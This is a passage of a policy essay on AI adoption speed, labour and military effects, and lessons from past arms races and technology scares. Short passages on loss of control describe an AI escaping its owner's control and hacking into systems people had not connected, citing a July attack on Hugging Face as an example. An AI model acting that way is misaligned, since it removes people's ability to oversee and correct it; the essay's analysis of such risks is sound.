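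Other surveys cover companies that are larger or more interested in AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. McKinsey surveyed employees rather than firms, and more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but the data cover only businesses whose payments the finance company Ramp can see.

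| What the figure counts | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% (second quarter of 2026) | Household survey, in Esposito and Zhang |
| US firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 24% (October 2026) | Census Bureau, in Esposito and Zhang |
| The same, for firms with at least 250 staff | 40.7% (October 2026) | Census Bureau, in Willison |
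| Businesses that paid for AI during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) | Ramp, in Benaich |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | 69% (early 2026) | Yotzov and colleagues |
| People who say their organisation uses AI regularly | Nearly 90% (May to June 2026) | McKinsey, in Benaich |

Workers seem to be well ahead of their employers in using AI. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, but 41% of people used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Much of that gap arises because the firm figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, also finds that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms had 32% of the employees. Not all of those employees use AI, so at least 9% of workers were apparently using it at workplaces that reported no use.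 The AI Futures Project describes this kind of bottom-up adoption, though it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

The Census data also allow a rough estimate of how fast AI is spreading. If every firm eventually uses AI and adoption follows an S-curve like the one for factory electrification, the rise from 17% to 24% in 11 months implies a speed *b* of about 0.47 a year. Getting from 10% to 90% of firms would then take about nine years, compared with 31 for electric power in factories. The old Census question gives almost the same speed. On this path, half of American firms would use AI by early 2029 and 90% by late 2033, which is much slower than in most urgent versions of premise 3. The comparison with electrification also overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as an adopter if one employee uses a chatbot, while the figures for electricity measured how much of the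 work the motors did.

Firms' plans fit this steady growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about that many did by the end of June. At the end of 2025, more than 20% expected to be using it in the first half of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that actual use was between 17% and 20% up to early May, so firms had been slightly too optimistic.

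#### Hours, revenue and results

People still spend little time using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study multiplied those shares by a saving of about 25% and estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. The same calculation would put their gain at about 1%.

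But counting the hours people spend with AI misses work that AI does alone, such as an agent fixing software overnight. AI Futures Project writers also doubt that time is the right measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. They suggest looking at how much people are willing to pay.

By that measure AI has grown very fast, though perhaps not steadily. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Revenue reflects what customers hope to gain as well as what they have already gained.

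AI's productivity gains are hard to find in national statistics. American output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

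The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said AI had reduced it and 95.7% saw no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

Young workers in a few occupations may be an exception. Esposito and Zhang cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. A similar tracker put the gap at 20% in August 2026. In Denmark, by contrast, researchers using detailed government records ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after adoption.

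These findings needn't conflict. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, for example, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.3%. That would be too small to notice in national figures, and most firms would truthfully report no change. The fall may also have other causes, since the same years include the recovery from the pandemic.

### Where the clock starts

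Whether AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology depends partly on the date you count from. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and finds that AI has spread faster than the internet did. Esposito and Zhang count from OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in February 2019 and find that AI's spread has been fast "but not without precedent".

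The comparison dates each technology from its first usable product: mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995 and GPT-2 in 2019. It also marks when each took a standard form that most people recognised, such as the IBM PC in 1981 or ChatGPT. The table compares how long each technology took to reach a similar share of American workers.

| Technology | Workers using it | Counting from | Years taken |
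|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% in 2026 | GPT-2 | 7 |
| Generative AI | 45% in 2026 | ChatGPT | 3.5 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | Commercial opening | 6 |
| Personal computers | 46% in 1993 | First mass-market models | 16 |
| Personal computers | 46% in 1993 | IBM PC | 12 |

AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, whether we count from the release of GPT-2 or ChatGPT. Compared with the internet, AI has spread at about the same rate if we count from GPT-2 and nearly twice as fast if we count from ChatGPT. ChatGPT seems the better match for the internet in 1995 because the public could start using both straight away, while GPT-2 mainly interested researchers and programmers. Counting AI from GPT-2 and the internet from 1995 therefore makes AI's spread look slower than it was.

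However, AI had an advantage over earlier technologies, because almost every office worker already had a computer and an internet connection by 2022. In 1995, a family that wanted the internet often had to buy an expensive computer first. Narayanan and Kapoor add that counting users ignores how much they use a technology. It treats someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as a typist who spent all day at a computer in 1984. Measured by amount of use, AI could have spread more slowly than the personal computer. So AI has probably reached people faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, but this doesn't show that it is changing their work faster.

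*AI as Normal Technology* offers a reason why AI's spread feels faster than it is. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell. With AI, everyone can use a new ability on the day they hear of it, so they have to keep deciding whether to use each one.

### How the pace affects jobs

Esposito and Zhang also built an economic model to show why pace matters. Total paid hours are roughly the hours each product takes times the number of products firms sell. AI reduces the hours per product as soon as a firm adopts it. Sales grow more slowly, because firms have to find customers and reorganise, and entrepreneurs need time to turn ideas into businesses that hire people.

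In one simulation, AI's efficiency rises by 50% and the effort needed to start a new project falls by 25%. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, firms immediately cut 4.75% of all paid hours and add back 0.17% by developing new products, so paid hours fall by about 4.6%. Real wages fall by 9% at first, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours never fall more than about 0.25% below their old level, because new work appears almost as quickly as old work disappears.

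The difference would be easy to notice. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). If employers cut 4.6% of hours entirely through layoffs, unemployment would roughly double. If AI spread over two years, the effect would be intermediate, with hours falling by 1.1% to 1.9% if firms' sales also adjusted slowly.

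Esposito and Zhang conclude that the payroll data so far rule out a sudden gain of this size, but they admit that the data fit a slow gain and no effect equally well. Both work for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI, so they have some reason to favor the finding that human work recovers. The recovery also depends on their assumptions. If people take more of their higher income as leisure, hours are still about 0.5% lower after 15 years.

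A larger problem is that the simulation covers a 50% improvement in efficiency, which is tiny compared with AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. The simulation is a good reason to think slow adoption protects workers from moderate improvements, but it offers little guidance about AGI, which might be able to do both the new jobs and the old ones.

### Effects that need few adopters

Adoption data mostly cover ordinary firms. Several of the effects people fear or hope for depend on far fewer adopters, so those effects could arrive at a very different speed.

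| Effect | Who has to use AI first | What mainly slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster economic growth | Most firms | Reorganising work, new equipment |
| Widespread job losses | Employers in many industries | The same, plus laws and customs |
| Fewer openings for beginners | Employers in a few occupations | Very little, as they can simply hire less |
| Military advantage | One country's armed forces | Testing, training, weapons |
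| Cyberattacks | One attacker | The target's defences |
| Biological attacks | One attacker | Materials, equipment, practical skill |
| Loss of control | One AI company | The company's own safeguards |

#### Armed forces

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because so much about it is secret and armies don't behave like markets. Their opponents say the three groups of adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. AI Futures Project writers note that the Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in their scenario.

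The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, showed AI in use on a large scale. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

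The Pentagon took nine years to get from starting Maven in 2017 to strikes on this scale. Installing a new model in an existing system is much quicker. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strikes, and Anthropic had first released Claude only three years earlier. A country that has already connected its sensors, databases and weapons could therefore benefit from a better model long before most of its companies do. It would still have a limited number of missiles, and hitting more targets in a day would not necessarily win a war. The deaths at Minab also show a danger of speed, since officers who approve hundreds of strikes a day have little time to check whether a building's database entry is still correct.

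#### Attackers

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption in an organisation. Their optimism about misuse is based instead on the balance between attack and defence. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, fast progress needn't lead to more harm.

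Software security offers some support for this. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, have for years been better than humans at finding many kinds of flaw. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

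In 2026 people found software flaws much faster than they could repair them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase over 2025 to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% had a fix.

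Large companies can do better at fixing flaws. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, and a fix protects users only once they install it. Repairs therefore have to spread through society with the usual delays, while an attacker needs just one machine that nobody has updated.

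Attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before, because the total has more than doubled while the share they exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, up from under 700. The steady share is still reassuring up to a point, since attackers evidently haven't found a use for most of the new discoveries, and it is good news when a defender reports a flaw first. But attackers may exploit some of this year's discoveries later.

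Biological attacks would probably take longer, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene when attackers try to obtain these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The delays that protect against a careless attacker may not stop a state or a well-funded group, which could already have a laboratory.

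#### AI companies

An AI company can use its own model on the day training finishes. It doesn't need customers to do so, and its staff are already experts. Alexander and colleagues think that Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow adoption are much weaker in this case, which seems right. This matters for an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside one company, and for loss of control, of which the July attack on Hugging Face was a small example.

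Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that a system must prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But a company that lets thousands of agents write its code and run its experiments has already deployed them, even if it hasn't sold them to anyone. It also has a strong incentive to trust them early if it thinks its rivals are doing the same.

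Slow adoption elsewhere could still limit the damage from an AI that escaped its owner's control, because fewer factories, weapons and bank accounts would be connected to AI for it to misuse. This protection is incomplete because an AI that is good at hacking could connect itself to systems that people had not connected.

### Which versions of the argument slow adoption weakens

Preparing society is somewhat less urgent if AI keeps spreading at its 2026 pace. Workers in most industries would then probably have most of a decade before AI changes their jobs thoroughly, which gives new work time to appear. But if Congress needs several years to set up wage insurance, even nine years is not much time. Young people in occupations exposed to AI may need help sooner. Better job statistics would be useful immediately, because today's can't distinguish a small effect from none.

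The evidence is mixed for people who want to speed up AI development in order to spread American AI around the world. Three quarters of American firms hadn't used AI in the Census Bureau's latest two-week period, so the market is far from settled, and a country that falls behind this year has time to win customers later. If Ding is right about earlier technologies, helping those firms use AI well would matter more than releasing the next model a few months earlier.

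Slow adoption is a serious objection to racing for AGI to gain economic dominance, because other countries would have years to catch up while the winner's firms reorganised. It is a much weaker objection to racing for a military or cyber advantage, because a few organisations could use AGI for this without waiting for wider adoption.

Slow adoption weakens the case for restraint the least, and only where that case relies on sudden mass unemployment. Cyberattacks and loss of control can happen before most firms adopt AI, but the defences against them have to reach hospitals, schools and power companies, which are often among the last to update their systems.

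## What earlier weapons races and technology scares show

A new weapon can change the balance of power without first spreading through the economy. Earlier arms races are therefore a closer comparison than factory motors for the military versions of the urgency argument. People in those races often believed they had only a few years to act. Historians can now check whether the rival was really racing, what was achieved by hurrying, and how long the winner stayed ahead.

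### The atomic bomb

In 1939 there were good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the year before, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. HistoryNet recounts that during the war, after the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one type of reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

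The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it in a letter. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield gives three reasons. The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of raw materials and workers. And Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

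The German estimate of the time needed was quite good. The Americans had far more resources and no one was bombing their factories, yet they did not test their first bomb until July 1945, three years after the German decision and two months after Germany surrendered.

Belfield calls the race a mistake, and for most of the war it was. But Roosevelt approved the programme eight months before Germany rejected its own, when nobody could have known what the Germans would decide. The more avoidable mistake was taking so long to find out. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe, captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that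 Germany had no atomic weapons. Germany was also far behind in reactor research.

The Germans had no idea how far ahead the Americans were. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes captured German physicists talking after they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the government, and that the bomb had nothing to do with uranium.

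The Manhattan Project continued after Strasbourg, although its original purpose was gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos once he knew that Germany had given up, but very few of his colleagues did the same. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the bomb was nearly ready. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned for the bomb to be used only if Japan had refused to surrender and President Truman made the decision himself. American planes bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

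The hurry to build the atomic bomb did nothing to deter Hitler, who had no bomb. Belfield thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because Congress would hardly have paid for such a project in peacetime. He suggests that if the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have been much more likely. This is possible, but it assumes that neither Britain nor the Soviet Union would have built a bomb before then. The bomb may also have shortened the war with Japan, though historians still disagree about how much.

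The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York recalls that most American atomic scientists predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years to build one. Most officials and members of Congress had forgotten the prediction or never heard it, and the Soviet test in August 1949 astonished them. Belfield thinks the Soviets caught up so quickly only because their spies had learned so much from the Manhattan Project.

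During those four years the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Mao's armies won the civil war in China. Many people in the West saw the bomb as a counterweight to the huge Soviet army, and it may have discouraged an invasion of Western Europe. But it didn't allow the United States to dictate terms or to stop the Soviets from building their own bomb.

The complete monopoly the United States had on the atomic bomb for four years is important evidence against premise 4 of the urgency argument. The bomb was a threshold weapon, and if any technology should have given its first owner lasting dominance, it was this one. However, the United States had only a handful of bombs at first and was unwilling to start another war to keep its monopoly. A country with a much larger advantage, or fewer scruples, might have gained more in four years.

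### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test caused a second alarm. A group of American scientists and politicians, the best known of whom was Edward Teller, wanted to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. The Super, as they called it, would use an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion and could be 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone. They argued that the Soviets were bound to build one eventually, and that if the United States held back, it would become a second-class power at best.

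The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the Super, or hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members at the October meeting supported one, though they gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. Their main objection was that its power had no limit, so it would be useful mostly for killing civilians. They also thought American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super.

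Six members wanted the United States to give up the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because the Americans would probably detect any test from outside the country that conducted it.

The committee had other work for the weapons laboratories. It wanted more nuclear material, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and research on "boosters", which use a small amount of fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. American scientists would therefore have kept learning about fusion even without a crash programme.

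Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, Mike, on November 1, 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, but used liquid fuel that was impractical for a weapon. A version that a plane could carry followed in March 1954. The Soviets tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American lead was therefore three years counting from Mike, or less than two counting from the version a plane could carry.

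The Soviet Union was competing, unlike Germany in 1942. Both countries started high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. York, who later ran one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
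| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

The American dates assume that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have prompted a crash programme, with better computers than in 1950 and several more years of theory to build on. York thinks the Soviets would probably have been slower in his alternative world, without the Mike test to show them that a much better design existed. In the real world, Mike's fallout may also have given them clues about how the design worked.

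York argues that even in the worst case, the Soviets would have gained only a few months, and that turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons takes years. The United States also had many more bombs and could produce them faster. In November 1952 it had tested an ordinary atomic bomb with the power of 500,000 tons of TNT, which was enough for almost any target.

York's argument is persuasive about military strength, but it depends on the United States reacting quickly in 1953. York also says little about how allies might have responded if they were frightened by a Soviet monopoly, even a short one. The committee's majority had also underestimated the Soviets, who built a hydrogen bomb within six years, when the majority had thought it "by no means certain" that they would have one within ten.

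York puts the chance that a delay would have led to an agreement on hydrogen bombs at much less than even, but thinks the risk of waiting was small enough to take. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb could be built, largely because he expected the Soviets to build one.

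### The missile gap

On August 26, 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Gaither Report, which President Eisenhower had commissioned, warned in November that the Soviets were getting ahead in missiles. If they had several hundred before the United States was ready, they might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate.

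Different parts of the American government had very different ideas of how many missiles the Soviets would have.

| Forecast made | For | Air Force | CIA | Army and Navy | Soviet strength, as later estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 100 | | 2 at the end of the year |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 105 to 120 in October |
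| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 250 | 75 to 125 | 75 to 125 | 105 to 120 in October |

The 1957 forecasts and the count for 1960 are from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The forecasts for mid-1961 are from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Day gives the figure of four in *Of myths and missiles*. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles by then, so it led by about ten to one.

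The August 1960 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, admits that analysts had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were making missiles. They couldn't positively identify a single launch site outside the known test range, so they reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would probably want. The Army's head of intelligence objected, correctly as it turned out, that the failure to find any sites was itself evidence and that ignoring it led to overestimates.

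A failed search proves more when it has covered more of the country. Suppose that the Soviets had ten launch sites scattered at random and that American cameras had photographed half of the likely places. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the cameras had covered only 5% of those places, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so finding nothing would prove very little.

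Satellites made this kind of search possible. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, took more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes combined, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the Americans that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate, lowered the estimated size of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still thought there were about 50.

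Several groups had reasons to believe the larger numbers. The Air Force stood to receive more money, and John F. Kennedy and other Democrats could accuse Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defences. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" because he wanted Americans to believe in Soviet power. These motives don't prove that the analysts were lying. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961 and soon told reporters that the gap was in America's favour, insists in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith.

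The comparison was also misleading. The Arms Control Association explains that analysts projected how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians compared that with how many the United States planned to build. Until January 1960, the Defense Department did not use estimates of what the Soviets would probably build. Forecasters can make the same mistake about a rival's AI if they assume the rival will use all its chips for one big project.

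The alarm had some good effects, such as more money for science education and better intelligence. But the government also started or accelerated about a dozen bomber and missile programmes at once. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. Belfield estimates that the scare brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by around five years. He also thinks the public announcement in October 1961 that there was no gap may have humiliated Khrushchev and contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

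But the Soviet threat was real. The September 1961 estimate also listed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. And after the missile gap, American analysts began to make the opposite mistake. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) called it a myth that they always overestimated Soviet deployments, and complained that they had underestimated future missile and bomber numbers for much longer than they had overestimated them. McNamara had noticed the problem himself, and in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* he predicted 600 to 700 Soviet launchers by fiscal 1968, above the official range of 514 to 582.

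Wohlstetter had been a leading analyst at RAND, where many people had worked on the missile gap, so he had a reputation to defend. But he was right that one famous false alarm doesn't make every later warning false.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The closest historical parallel to the AI race was a technology scare, not a weapons race. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, talk and respond to spoken commands. Many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it was already doing in memory chips.

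The Fifth Generation project was much smaller than people imagined. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described it as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the moon landings. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the cost as ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and says it employed around 100 young engineers.

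Other countries responded quickly. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Program between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. That was more than twice the cost of the Japanese project that had helped inspire it. In Europe, the Fifth Generation prompted a joint research programme called ESPRIT and a British one called Alvey, according to Philip Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*.

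Japan was pursuing roughly the technology that people feared, but it chose the wrong approach. Its engineers built specialised machines for logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules. By 1992 the computer industry had moved in another direction, and the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone who wanted it. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times story from that June in which the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, recalls that critics had first called the project too reckless and were now complaining that it hadn't achieved its grand goals.

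DARPA's programme also collapsed before producing the intelligent machines it had promised. Neither country could have built them at the time, so it hardly mattered which moved faster. The money wasn't entirely wasted, since both sides trained researchers and Europe's companies and universities learned to work together. Treleaven counts the Japanese project as a success, mainly for how it brought experts together to agree on a plan.

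This case is a warning against assuming that a rival's ambitious plan will work, but it is less useful as a forecast for AI in 2026. In 1982 no machine could do what the Japanese were promising, while today's models can already do much of it. The leading companies on both sides also use broadly similar methods.

### Early attempts at control

Some people who want to restrain AI argue that governments must agree on controls before the technology spreads. Governments tried this with the atomic bomb when only one country had it. Oppenheimer and Rabi had worked out much of the original idea for international control, and in June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American version to the United Nations.

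Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could have used its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned before the controls began. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December 1946, and the plan was never adopted.

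The American and Soviet governments disagreed largely about who should take the first risk. If controls came first, the Soviets would have to open their country to inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. If disarmament came first, the Americans would have to give up their bombs while the Soviet Union remained closed. Belfield cites historians who blame a lack of American interest as well as Stalin's distrust. So acting early wasn't enough to secure an agreement. The American lead also made agreement harder in one respect, because the Soviets had little reason to accept a freeze while they were behind.

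The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows both the value and the weakness of a treaty without inspections. It bans developing or keeping biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined it. President Nixon had renounced such weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stock. But the Soviet Union, a co-sponsor of the treaty, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

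Belfield thinks the Soviets did this at least partly because they assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, this was another race based on a mistake, and this time the country racing was breaking a treaty. The United States had made a real sacrifice but had no convincing way to prove it. A promise to stop training powerful AI models would have the same problem if other countries couldn't check that it was being kept.

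Efforts to control long-range missiles came later and were more successful. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit them in 1972, 15 years after the first Soviet test. By then each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without needing permission. The agreement capped enormous arsenals but did not abolish any weapons, so it was far less ambitious than the Baruch Plan. Still, it is evidence against the idea that no useful agreement is possible once a race has begun.

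### When waiting would have cost more

A history that includes only false alarms is misleading, because hurrying was sometimes right. Britain began developing radar in 1935, and by the summer of 1940 it had a chain of stations along its coast, linked by telephone to the people who directed its fighters. Without this early warning, the Battle of Britain would have been much harder to win. Building the stations and training the crews took years, so waiting until the war started would have been too late.

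The Astral Codex Ten post on technology races mentions radar as a race Britain perhaps won, but expresses doubt that it was a race in the usual sense. Germany also had good radar, but Britain gained an advantage by connecting its stations to its air defences in time for a particular battle. Britain hurried because war was approaching, and it would have had equally good reason to hurry if Germany had had no radar.

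If the German government had decided in 1942 to pursue an atomic bomb, and the war had lasted another year or two, an American delay could have been disastrous. In 1941 even a small chance of this justified a large research programme, but it didn't justify going another three years without finding out much about what Germany was doing.

Some intelligence estimates have also made rivals look slower than they were. Belfield mentions an American forecast that the Soviets would take ten years to build an atomic bomb, more than twice as long as they needed. A government relying on this forecast would have had much less time to prepare than it thought.

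### How far the comparison with AI goes

In two of the four scares, the rival wasn't doing what people feared. Germany had no large bomb project for most of the war, and the Soviets deployed only a handful of their first intercontinental missiles. The Soviets did race to build a hydrogen bomb, and Japan did try to build intelligent computers, though it failed. These four cases can't show how often races are imaginary, because they are famous partly for being dramatic mistakes or dangerous successes. History books are much less likely to include warnings that led to sensible preparations, after which nothing happened. Belfield also looked specifically for mistaken races, though he mentions counterexamples.

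Historians also cannot rerun any of these cases with a different decision. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers compare AI with nuclear weapons, cites Toby Ord on this point. It also lists important differences between the two technologies, including that AI is progressing faster, is mostly software and is dominated by private companies.

Thieves could use a stolen AI model much sooner than stolen nuclear secrets because the model is software. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model would need only enough chips to run it. Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, but they have thousands of ordinary uses, so governments can't treat every large buyer as a suspect.

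A short lead can be more valuable in AI while it lasts, because a company can copy a new model immediately. York could dismiss a difference of a few months in the first hydrogen bomb test because building up a stock of weapons took years. Whether months matter in AI depends on what the copies can do, which can't be inferred from the hydrogen bomb.

Rivals' progress in AI is also harder to observe from a distance than progress in nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, and distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the photograph won't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. On the other hand, anyone can test the best Chinese open-weight models, though not models that haven't been released, whereas American analysts in 1960 couldn't buy a Soviet missile and test it.

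Private companies also make AI harder to stop than the Manhattan Project was. The American government alone could have ended its bomb programme after the Strasbourg papers arrived. As a share of GDP, the spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 is around five times the Manhattan Project's at its peak, though not all of it is for AI. If the American government discovered that China had no plan to build AGI, those companies would still be competing with one another.

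The weapons cases are weakest as evidence about loss of control. Atomic bombs have no goals and can't copy themselves, so their owners mainly worried about accidents and what other people would do with them. The nearest thing to a shared danger was the possibility that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, American physicists calculated how much energy a reaction in the air would gain and lose and concluded that it wouldn't sustain itself, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

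## Whether a race is a reason to speed up or to slow down

Suppose that the United States and China are racing, and that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether each should then go as fast as it can depends on what each side expects the other to do, and on who suffers if somebody builds a dangerous AI in a hurry.

### Two payoff tables

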